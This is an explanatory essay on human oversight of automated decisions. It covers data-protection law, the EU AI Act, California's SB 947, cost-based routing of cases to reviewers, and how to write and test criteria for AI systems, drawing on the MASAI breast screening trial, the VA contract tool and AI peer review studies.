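A reviewer who approves everything may not satisfy the law either. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) records the ICO's early view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its finding that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. Many had described their tools as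 decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it shows that an employer can be wrong about whether its decisions are solely automated.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 26(2) also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system.

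Article 14 requires a person to confirm each output only for some uses of biometric identification, so it leaves more room for criteria-setters than Article 22 does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, where people watch results across many cases and redesign or retrain the system. A criteria-setter who studies results and rewrites the criteria is doing systemic oversight. Gaube and colleagues think effective oversight will often need both, along with compliance staff who enforce legal and contractual duties.

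The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, puts more weight on real-time oversight. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls this potentially the most consequential stage, because a person can still step in before anybody is harmed. Systemic oversight alone might satisfy Article 14 for some systems, but writing criteria and never watching the results almost certainly would not.

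Courts haven't had a chance to settle the question because the duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

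### California's law on dismissals

California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as a personnel file or witness interviews. An employer that can't corroborate the output may not use it for the decision.

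The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) describes software that examines an employee's timecards and reports chronic absenteeism. A reviewer opens the employee's file and finds that the absences were protected leave, so the employer cannot act on the report. Better criteria might prevent the same mistake, but the employer would still need someone to check the next dismissal.

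The law does not define "primarily relies". Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. This gives a cautious employer a reason to have a person check every such case. The law does not cover hiring, though a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have. The first article gives the law's effective date as 1 July 2027, and the second gives it as 1 January 2027.

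| Rule | Applies from | Is it enough for people to set the criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | 2018 | Only under an exception, and with the safeguards that go with it |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | 5 February 2026 | Often, if people can obtain human intervention and contest decisions; special category data has stricter conditions |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No, but monitoring the system with the power to override and stop it might be |
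| California SB 947 | 1 July 2027, or 1 January 2027 on one account | No, if the employer relies primarily on AI to discipline or dismiss |

### Whether some people are owed a hearing

Even if the claims agency's AI never misapplied the criteria, a claimant who lost their only income could still object that nobody had listened to them.

Part of this objection is about accuracy. Whoever wrote the criteria had to decide in advance which differences between claimants would matter. A claimant's life may include something the writer never thought of, and the agency can't weigh it unless someone hears about it. Checking decisions against the written criteria would never reveal this omission, because the AI applied the criteria correctly. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) similarly says that something true of a large part of the population may not be true of the person whose case is being decided.

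The stronger argument is that people are entitled to put their case even if nothing they say would change the outcome. A serious decision is something an institution does to a person, and that person should be able to address someone who can answer and has the power to decide differently. On this view, a low error rate is good but does not meet the obligation. The Dutch Data Protection Authority makes a related point when it suggests that human discretion may protect human dignity if the process leaves room for it.

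In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments, with a chance to speak to the decision-maker in person. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it held that officials could stop disability benefits without a full hearing beforehand. The court weighed the person's interest against the government's costs and considered how far a hearing would reduce the risk of error. This test treats a hearing largely as a means to accuracy, so it omits the main concern of anyone who thinks people are owed a hearing whether or not it makes decisions more accurate.

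One reply is that a cursory reader doesn't give the claimant a hearing. The claimant doesn't know who the reader is and can't speak to them, and the reader has about six minutes to look at a form. The UK's safeguards might come closer to a hearing, since they at least let claimants make representations and obtain human intervention.

This is a good argument against token readers, but it doesn't show that people don't need a hearing. Safeguards that depend on a request help only those who make one. The ICO warns that children, people with certain disabilities and people in precarious financial situations may be less able to understand or challenge a decision. A real hearing also has drawbacks, because the listener may be biased and may favour people who present themselves well. The Dutch Data Protection Authority adds that a request for more information can feel like a burden.

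The agency should therefore identify the decisions that call for a hearing before it works out which ones are worth reading. Ending someone's only income and accusing someone of fraud are strong candidates. If 500 of its 100,000 claims were of this kind, a one-hour conversation for each would take 500 hours a year, a twentieth of what the agency now spends on reading. The agency would have to hold each conversation before it made the decision.

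### A rule for the remaining cases

For the remaining cases, the agency can compare what a reader is likely to prevent with what the reader is likely to cost. A person should read a case if

*p* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *w* × *G* + *k*

Here *p* is the chance that the AI's decision is wrong, *c* is the catch rate and *H* is the harm of an uncorrected error, so the left side is the harm a reader can expect to prevent. On the right, *w* is the wrong-overturn rate, *G* is the harm done when a reader changes a right decision to a wrong one, and *k* is the cost of reading the case. If *H* equals *G* and *k* is zero, this becomes the earlier condition for when review reduces the number of errors.

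In the first two rows of the table, both harms are $2,000 and reading costs $25. The last two rows use the same routine claim, but a wrongful refusal is much more serious than a wrongful payment.

| Case | *p* | *c* | *w* | *H* | *G* | Expected harm prevented | Expected harm caused, plus cost | Does a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful claim | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.01 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $100 | $18 + $25 = $43 | Yes |
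| Routine claim | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.005 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $6 | $9.90 + $25 = $34.90 | No |
| Routine claim, AI refuses | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.005 | $15,000 | $2,000 | $45 | $9.90 + $25 = $34.90 | Yes |
| Routine claim, AI pays | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.005 | $2,000 | $15,000 | $6 | $74.25 + $25 = $99.25 | No |

Reading the doubtful claim is worth about $57 more than it costs. Reading the routine claim in the second row would do harm on average even if it were free, because it prevents only $6 of harm while wrong overturns cost $9.90.

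The last two rows show why it may make sense to route refusals and approvals differently. A person who reviews a claim the AI refused might save the claimant from a $15,000 loss, while a person who reviews an approved claim might cause such a loss by wrongly refusing it. An agency that sends reviewers a random tenth of all cases ignores this difference.

Solving the inequality for *p* shows that reading is worthwhile when the probability of error exceeds (*wG* + *k*) ÷ (*cH* + *wG*). This threshold is about 4.4% with the first row's rates and about 5.7% with the second row's. The agency could then set up confidence-based escalation, in which the AI attaches a confidence score to each decision and the software sends low-scoring cases to a reader. With the first row's rates, a person would read every claim that scored below about 95.6%.

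### What breaks the rule

**Badly calibrated scores.** A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right, so that about 95% of the decisions given 95% confidence are correct. The EDPS warns that automated systems often can't reliably assess the limits of their own abilities. Suppose the AI reports 99% confidence on 10,000 claims but is wrong on 10% of them. With the first row's other figures, no one reads these claims under the rule, and the agency loses $57 on each, or $570,000 in total.

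The agency can fix this by replacing the AI's stated confidence with the error rate people have measured at that confidence level. It can take a few hundred claims that the AI scored at about 99%, have people decide them without seeing the AI's decisions, and count how many the AI got wrong. It should repeat this whenever it changes the model or the criteria, since the same score may then correspond to a different error rate.

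**Confident errors.** Calibration applies to groups of cases, so even a perfectly calibrated AI will be confidently wrong on some claims. If it decides 10,000 claims with 99% confidence in each, about 100 decisions will be wrong, and the rule sends none of those claims to a reviewer. The agency also won't learn about these errors from the claims its reviewers read, because those are the ones the AI was less confident about.

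The EDPS illustrates the danger with Babylon Health's symptom checker, which patients used through Britain's National Health Service. The healthcare regulator reported in 2018 that the checker had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. Patients whom the checker wrongly reassured had little reason to ask for a doctor.

Some cases should therefore go to a person regardless of the confidence score. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should alert an operator when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. A check for unusually large sums could catch the error in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's example, where a misplaced comma makes an ordinary amount look like fraud. Such checks take little effort, but they catch only the kinds of error that someone has thought of. To find other errors, people would also have to decide a random sample of the cases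 with high confidence scores.

**Irreversible harm.** The harm from an error that review misses depends on whether it can be put right later. If a wrongly refused claimant can appeal and receive the money within a month, *H* might be $300 instead of $2,000. Reading the doubtful claim in the first row would then prevent only $15 of expected harm, so under the rule no one would read it. That is reasonable if wrongly refused claimants do appeal and their appeals succeed. But if an error delays a cancer diagnosis, an appeal can't restore the chance to treat the cancer early.

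Averages can also hide a loss that nobody would accept if they saw it directly. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly causing someone to lose their home. If the agency values that loss at $50,000, and the other figures are the same as for the routine claim, reading a case prevents $15 of expected harm and costs about $35. The rule therefore leaves all 10,000 unread, and about ten people lose their homes. If someone read every case and caught 30% of the errors, about seven people would still lose their homes. It may be better to make the decision reversible, for instance by giving every household notice and time to respond before it takes effect.

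The catch rate in the rule can fall when reviewers have too many claims to read. If the agency sends people only its 10,000 complicated claims, or 40 a day, six reviewers can spend about an hour on each. If it then keeps only one reviewer to save money, each claim gets about ten minutes. If the catch rate on doubtful claims falls from 50% to 20% as a result, reading one prevents $40 of expected harm and costs $43. The whole queue is then no longer worth reading, even though each claim looked worth reading when the agency set its threshold.

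A limit on the queue prevents this. If more cases qualify than reviewers can read properly, the agency should rank them by expected net benefit and have people start at the top. It also needs a plan for the cases below the cut-off, such as delaying the decision. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, calls for manageable caseloads and suggests a return to manual review if automated decisions fall below acceptable levels. That fallback needs enough trained people who are free to do the work, so an agency that has let five of its six reviewers go couldn't use it to handle 400 claims a day.

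Routing can itself be a legally significant decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a hospital triages incoming patients using software that predicts how urgently they need care. This counts as automated decision-making if there is no meaningful human involvement, even if every patient eventually sees a doctor. A claims agency would face the same question if it used a score to move some people to a queue that took three months longer.

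### Routing in breast cancer screening

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on how routing works. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this standard double reading or to screening with AI support. In the second group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on higher-risk images the AI also marked suspicious areas.

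*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the number of readings and the cancers found. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due.

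| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were "in situ", meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of those might never have caused harm.

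The interval cancers matter most for judging the routing. If the AI gave a low score to a mammogram that showed cancer, and the only radiologist to read it also missed it, the cancer could still come to light when the woman developed symptoms. The count therefore includes confident errors that routing would otherwise hide. The AI group had slightly fewer interval cancers. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse, and it met that standard on this measure. Few organisations have a similar way to find missed errors, because a claimant whom the agency wrongly refused, for example, may never come back.

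Radiologists in the AI group also had help from the AI's scores and marks, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from routing. That help can also mislead radiologists. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of experience.

A radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, and the AI decided only whether a second radiologist would read it too. The equivalent at the claims agency would be to keep one reviewer on every claim and add another for the doubtful ones. Leaving 90,000 claims with no reader is a much bigger step, and the trial provides no direct evidence that it would be safe.

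## Writing criteria that an AI system can apply

Once people stop reading the 90,000 routine claims, the claims agency can influence those decisions only through its criteria. But it wrote its existing criteria for staff who could ask a colleague what a phrase meant.

### Rules and standards

The main choice is between rules and standards, which the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts under it, but leave the content of a standard largely to whoever judges the case afterwards. A ban on driving above 55 miles an hour on an expressway is a rule. If the law instead banned driving there at an excessive speed, it would be a standard, and a court would have to decide what was excessive on that road in that weather.

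Kaplow treated this distinction as separate from complexity. A rule can have twenty exceptions, and an official can apply a standard crudely by looking at a single fact. Many criteria combine rules and standards. For example, "File within 60 days unless you have a good reason" has a rule for the deadline and a standard for excuses.

His main argument is about how much work rules and standards take. A rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to settle the hard questions in advance. A standard takes more work each time an official applies it or someone tries to predict how an official will apply it to them. Rules therefore tend to save work overall when similar cases come up often. Suppose the claims agency receives 4,000 late claims a year, and a reviewer needs six minutes to weigh a claimant's excuse but only one minute to check it against a list of accepted reasons. If the list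 takes 80 hours to write, it saves about 333 hours of reviewing in the first year. With only 400 late claims, it would save about 33 hours, and the agency might do better to leave the question to its reviewers.

A language model changes this calculation because it can apply a standard almost as quickly and cheaply as a rule, so the saving of 333 hours disappears. Claimants still need to know which excuses will succeed, though, and the agency may be tempted to skip the list and just tell the model to be fair. Somebody or something would then still have to decide what "fair" means.

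### Who fills the gaps in a standard

The agency's criterion on late claims reads: "Refuse claims filed late unless the claimant has a good reason." A woman files 20 days late because her father died a week before the deadline. One reviewer accepts this, another asks for a death certificate, and a third thinks she could have filed sooner after the funeral. The criterion allows all three responses, so none of the reviewers has misread it.

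If a language model decides her claim, it has to make the same choices unless the criteria settle them. Its answer then depends on its training and the rest of the prompt, and nobody at the agency chose that answer.

One model with one prompt will probably treat similar claimants more alike than six reviewers who each have their own view of what counts as a good reason. If the model applies the wrong interpretation, it will repeat the error across many claims, but a repeated error is easier to find and correct than six people's private habits.

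A human reviewer who is unsure how to apply a criterion can ask a supervisor, who then learns that it is unclear. A model will usually produce a decision without asking. The agency might also switch to a newer model that applies a criterion such as "good reason" more strictly, so that claimants face a different policy even though nobody has changed the written criteria.

The designers of the Dutch student grants system that Bovens and Zouridis studied had to choose definitions, because a conventional program can't apply an undefined phrase like "good reason". Because a language model can apply such a phrase as written, an agency can now automate a standard without anyone noticing that it needed a definition.

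### Rewriting one criterion

The agency can start with its terms. "Late" looks precise, but the period might begin on the day of the event or the day the claimant learned of it, and end when the claimant posts the form or when the agency receives it. "Good reason" could cover anything from a coma to a busy month. A definition might be:

> A claim is late if the agency received it more than 60 calendar days after the event it concerns. A good reason is something outside the claimant's control that kept them from filing, provided they filed within 30 days after it ended. A serious illness or a death in the close family counts. For a death, the 30 days start on the date of death.

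The next step is to specify which evidence the model should consider, because a claimant may mention an illness only in an attached letter or in a phone call that the agency logged. The criteria also have to state how much proof a claimant needs, or the model may accept one claimant's word and require a doctor's letter from another.

> Read the whole claim form, every attachment and the agency's record of calls and letters. Take the date of receipt from the agency's register. Accept the claimant's account of the reason unless a document contradicts it.

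The last sentence is a policy decision. It will let some false excuses through, in return for not refusing people who have no paperwork.

Some claimants deserve an exception even though nothing kept them from filing:

> Treat a late claim as on time if the agency told the claimant a later deadline and they met it, or if the agency's online form was out of service on the last day and they filed the next day.

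Examples of decided cases show how a criterion's wording applies to particular facts. The most useful examples are close to the boundary between meeting the criterion and failing it, and pairs that differ in only one fact show where that boundary is.

| Facts | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital from day 40 to day 75, filed on day 90 | Treat as on time | Filed 15 days after leaving hospital |
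| In hospital from day 40 to day 75, filed on day 130 | Refuse as late | Filed 55 days after leaving hospital |
| Did not know about the deadline, filed on day 70 | Refuse as late | Nothing outside the claimant's control kept them from filing |
| Agency's letter gave the deadline as day 75, filed on day 70 | Treat as on time | The agency gave the wrong date |

Finally, the AI needs an alternative to accepting or refusing:

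> Send the claim to a case reviewer without deciding it if the date of receipt is missing, an attachment is unreadable, a document contradicts the claimant's account, or the claimant gives a reason unlike any of those above. Tell the reviewer which of these applies.

The woman whose father died filed 27 days after his death, so the agency now treats her claim as on time and doesn't require a death certificate. If human reviewers read a tenth of the 4,000 late claims, they will have fewer than two a day.

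The new version still contains standards, since the AI has to judge whether an illness was serious and whether it kept the claimant from filing. A list of qualifying illnesses would be long and would still miss some. Its rules will also produce hard cases, such as a claimant who files 31 days after leaving hospital. The agency could let the AI excuse people who only just miss the limit, but that brings back a vague standard where the rule was meant to replace one. Sending near misses to a person is probably better if there are few of them. The people who wrote the criterion may also change their minds about it when they see actual decisions, which is called criteria drift.

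### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to veterans, used an AI tool with badly written criteria to review its contracts. President Trump had given agencies 30 days to do these reviews. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, joined the VA on 17 March for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. He finished the first version of the tool on his second day. It labelled contracts "munchable" if the VA could supposedly do without them.

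In *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to "Munch" Contracts Related to Veterans' Health*, ProPublica examined the tool's instructions with experts in AI and government procurement. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model the VA already had under contract. The opening pages of a contract often contain little about the work, so even a good definition of an essential service would have been hard to apply.

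The prompt's instructions were to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but they did not define "core medical/benefits" or explain what made a consultant necessary. The model also had to judge whether prices were reasonable, but the prompt included no normal prices for comparison. The model flagged internet service for VA offices on the grounds that it was several layers removed from patient care and that staff could probably provide it. It also flagged audit and compliance work as "soft services", in one case while describing the work as essential to accurate medical records and billing.

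More than 500 contracts got the label because the prompt listed their services as easy for VA staff to take over. This factual assumption was doubtful, since the VA had a hiring freeze and officials, ProPublica reports, wanted to cut about 80,000 jobs. Lavingia acknowledged that outside firms might do some of this work better.

The tool also took contract values from the text, although public databases had the correct figures. It valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, a total of more than $37 billion, but some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected these errors.

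In one case the model marked every field of a contract "not found" and still called it munchable, because it had no evidence that the work supported patients. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. Telling the model to send contracts with missing information to a person would have prevented that decision.

Revision seems to have made the criteria more one-sided. Lavingia thought that one set of instructions probably came from a colleague's complaint that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. ProPublica found that the only clarifications responding to past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. If the claims agency added examples only of excuses it had wrongly accepted, it would similarly make its AI more likely to refuse claims. The experts also said that adding text to the instructions, especially irrelevant text,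 can make a model's results worse.

A current model could read whole contracts and would probably misread fewer values. It still couldn't determine whether the VA had staff to maintain ceiling lifts unless somebody supplied that information. Waldo Jaquith, who had overseen IT contracting at the US Treasury, told ProPublica that AI was the wrong tool for the job altogether. The evidence doesn't show whether he was right, because nobody tried the task with good criteria and full documents.

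Both Lavingia and the VA said people made the final decisions. Lavingia said he gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and that no contract ended "without human review". He also said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow his code's output. Pete Kasperowicz, the VA's press secretary, said cancellations followed multiple reviews by employees, including contracting experts and senior staff.

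If so, these employees were case reviewers, and the harm depended on how many of the tool's errors they caught. ProPublica found that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts and that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, but it could not establish how many cancellations resulted from the tool. For reviews before Lavingia arrived, employees described having only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited justifications to 255 characters. This shows that the VA had recently given its staff little room to object, but not how carefully they checked his list.

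### An official prompt for peer review

Academic journals have become interested in AI review because they have more papers than their reviewers can read. *TMLR*, a machine-learning journal, used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19 days, according to *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026).

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University (2026) tested whether AI could write better reviews than people. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service whose reviewers comment on draft papers before the authors submit them to a journal. Harvard IQSS's *rapidPeer* describes the reviewers as experts in their fields at leading institutions. The service also pays them, which journals seldom do, so the human reviews were probably better than average.

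Times Higher Education reports that King and Worthington had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a matching review for each of 134 human reviews of 124 papers, submitted between 2019 and 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each pair using rapidPeer's criteria and chose the AI review every time. Three former editors of leading journals judged ten randomly chosen pairs by the same criteria and preferred the AI review in 87% of cases. If each editor judged all ten, that is 26 of 30 judgements. The AI reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas assessed, including methods, theory and the use of sources.

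King and Worthington propose that some journals stop routinely using human referees. Each journal would publish an official AI prompt. An author would use it to get an AI review of the paper, then submit a dossier of the paper, the review and a response to it. The editor would read the dossier, perhaps run a second AI review with private prompts, and ask a human referee only if it seemed necessary.

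The editor would remain a case reviewer under this plan, since a person would still decide on every paper. Referees would no longer take part routinely, and whoever wrote the official prompt would become a criteria-setter. Authors could run the prompt as often as they liked and revise until the AI stopped objecting, which would improve some papers but only polish the surface of others. The editor's private prompts would offer some protection against such polishing, but authors couldn't contest criteria they hadn't seen.

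### How much the comparison shows

The political scientist Musgrave argues in his newsletter that King and Worthington claim too much when they conclude from a small and limited sample that AI review "dominates" human review. The editors' verdict is indeed based on only ten pairs, regardless of how many judgements they made.

His most serious objection is that neither the editors nor GPT-5.5 had the papers being reviewed. A review that described a serious flaw in the statistics could impress a judge even if the paper had no such flaw. At the claims agency, the equivalent would be rating refusal letters on how well they were written without opening the claims.

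Musgrave also points out that AI judges tend to favour text written by AI, and that the study had no placebo test to separate style from substance. Such a test could have an AI rewrite the human reviews without changing their points, then check whether the judges rated them higher. He adds that a good referee picks out the few problems that matter, while a review can score well on a rubric by covering everything.

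Several of these objections came from a review that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from his own prompt. He found the process fairly satisfactory and admits that a sharp machine review of the paper gives some support to the paper's argument, but he still rejects AI as a substitute for human judgement.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours scoring 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They scored each criticism on whether it was correct, significant and supported by evidence. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. This makes it less likely that the AI reviews in King and Worthington's study won on style alone. The errors also mean that an author answering the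 official AI review would sometimes have to respond to an incorrect criticism.

Researchers seem fairly receptive to AI reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey at a large AI conference that received 5,834 responses. Respondents preferred AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey was optional, so people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

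### Whether prompts fix today's standards in place

Musgrave describes a criticism that would apply even if every AI review were accurate. On this view, AI review is partly a matter of power, and a prompt makes permanent whatever ideas about good research were dominant when someone wrote it. Nesseler (2026), in *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, expects something similar, though he also objects to making authors wait half a year for reports that their own AI could produce in seconds.

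*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) shows with a mathematical model how this could happen. In the model, an AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with its answer to a question, and accepts disagreeing papers with probability *r*. Suppose the AI's answer is wrong and researchers write 100 original papers, of which a share *q* = 80% reach the right answer. The AI accepts all 20 wrong papers because they agree with it and, on average, 80*r* of the right ones. If *r* is below 25%, that is fewer than 20, so most of the accepted papers support the wrong answer. In general, this happens when *r* is less than (1 − *q*)/*q*.

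The result depends on the assumption that the AI accepts dissenting papers at the same rate whether they are right or wrong. A real AI reviewer that can recognise strong evidence would do better, and telling it in the prompt to judge the methods before the conclusion might help. But this instruction needs testing on papers that were unpopular and later proved correct before anyone relies on it.

Using several AI reviewers may not add many different views. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of their criticisms, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. Human reviewers also enforce the fashions of their field, but they differ enough that an unusual paper may find a sympathetic one.

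King and Worthington concede part of the point. According to Times Higher Education, their paper warns that AI reviews could push science towards homogeneous arguments and conclusions, and King asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should decide what counts as good science. A reasonable defence of written prompts is that anyone can read an official prompt, criticise it and propose a change, whereas referees' standards are mostly invisible. Journals can also write different prompts. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* recommends AI support that is specific to each journal, open to challenge by authors and limited to tasks the journal can validate.

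That defence works only if journals revise their prompts. Akhil Bhardwaj, a management scholar at the University of Bath, points out in Times Higher Education that an author can question a human reviewer and change their mind. If an official prompt leads the AI to object to an unorthodox method, an author may persuade the editor to make an exception for one paper, but the next author who uses that method will face the same objection. Journals would therefore need a way for authors to challenge the prompt itself and a deadline for reconsidering it.

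### Who should write the criteria

Lavingia could write working code, but he didn't know which contracts a hospital depends on. Subject experts are the obvious people to supply that knowledge. At the claims agency, experienced reviewers would know that claimants often give the real reason for a delay in a phone call, and that some illnesses keep people from filing long after they leave hospital. But experts are worse at judging their own assumptions. For example, critics fear that a journal's prompt would entrench the standards of senior scholars, who are also the people best qualified to write it.

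A person with legal authority should approve any wording that changes who gets paid, such as accepting a claimant's account without documents. Expertise doesn't give anyone that authority. If legislation sets the 60-day deadline, neither the claims manager nor an engineer who finds 30 days easier to process can shorten it. Approval means little if the person doesn't understand the wording, so the agency should show them claims that the new version would decide differently.

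People affected by the decisions know things that neither group does. A claimants' organisation could point out that hospitals take weeks to issue discharge letters, or that people with unstable housing often miss the agency's post. They also have an interest in the result. ProPublica reports that after Lavingia published his code, VA contractors contacted him to protect their contracts or learn why they had lost them. This interest is a good reason not to give contractors the final say, but a contractor could also have explained to him what ceiling lifts are for.

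The company that trained the model also influences the decisions, because the model's training helps settle whatever the criteria leave open. An agency can reduce this influence by defining the terms in its criteria, but can't remove it while the criteria contain standards.

An experienced reviewer could draft the late-claims criterion, with an engineer checking that the AI can get the records the criterion mentions. A lawyer would compare the draft with the legislation, and claimants' representatives would comment before a named criteria-setter signed it. If they disagree about a type of claim, such as one from a carer who was too exhausted to file, the criteria-setter has to choose an answer or send those claims to a person. If the wording were left vague so that everyone could agree to it, the model would end up making the choice.

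## Testing and revising the criteria against real cases

The claims agency now has a signed criterion for late claims, with definitions and examples. The people who wrote it will probably want to change it as soon as they see it applied, because people often learn what their criteria are by judging cases. The main difficulty with relocation is that it takes people away from reading cases, which is how they would learn what to write.

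### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, coined the term "criteria drift" for this effect. They watched as nine people who built products with language models used EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks on a model's output. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and write a sentence about each. The participants had up to 40 minutes to mark its answers good or bad and settle on a set of checks.

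Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they went along. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad answer they hadn't thought of, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, started by rejecting any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another wasn't sure whether the model should be allowed to list Nike if the tweet mentioned it only as a hashtag, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

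Nine volunteers working on someone else's task can't show how common criteria drift is. The claims agency's staff have read claims for years, so their views on bereavement and hospital stays may be fairly settled, but they have never seen how a language model misreads a claim.

Criteria can also drift for worse reasons than learning. When the participants relaxed "all" to "most", they brought the criterion closer to what the model was already doing. That may have been sensible, or they may have lowered their standard to fit the model. Similarly, a claims manager who reads forty refusals for missing paperwork might come to think that the agency should require paperwork. The manager can partly guard against this by deciding each claim before seeing the AI's decision.

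*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a similar expansion of criteria with no people involved. Software derived new criteria from comparisons between pairs of AI answers, and the list grew as new errors appeared. So lists of criteria may grow partly because new cases contain problems that earlier ones didn't, even if nobody changes their mind.

### The order of the test

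The agency could test its criterion on some of last year's 4,000 late claims like this:

1. Draw 500 late claims at random and set 300 of them aside unread.
2. Have two experienced people decide the other 200 independently, without seeing the AI's decisions or each other's.
3. Go through every claim on which they disagree, settle it and write down why they disagreed.
4. Revise the criteria, and decide again any claims that the revision affects.
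5. Run the AI on the 200 claims and investigate each decision that differs from the people's. Return to step 4 if the criteria are at fault.
6. Once the criteria stop changing, have two people decide the 300 unused claims in the same way, then run the AI on them and count its errors.

The last step, confirming the criteria on 300 unused claims, matters because the criteria-setter has already adjusted the wording to suit the first 200. Good results on those 200 therefore don't show that the criteria work on other claims. If the AI gets 12 of the 300 wrong, its error rate on late claims is probably between 2% and 7%. If the agency then rewrites the criteria to fix those 12 errors, it needs another unused set to confirm the new version.

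A random sample shows how the AI will do on ordinary work, but it may contain only one or two exhausted carers or claimants with protected addresses. The agency should collect difficult claims in a separate set and report those results on their own. In the Hindustan Times, software engineer Spurthi Tallam gives the same advice to buyers of AI systems, because they can learn little about either routine or difficult cases from a single score for an unexplained mixture of the two.

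### How much two readers agree

Suppose the two readers agree on 170 of the 200 claims and each approves 80% of them. Their decisions would look like this:

| | Reader B approves | Reader B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A approves | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| Reader A refuses | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

They agree 85% of the time, but two people who each approved 80% of claims at random would also agree fairly often. They would both approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of claims and both refuse 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so their chance agreement would be 68%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is the share of the possible improvement on chance that the readers achieved:

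κ = (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.17 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 0.53

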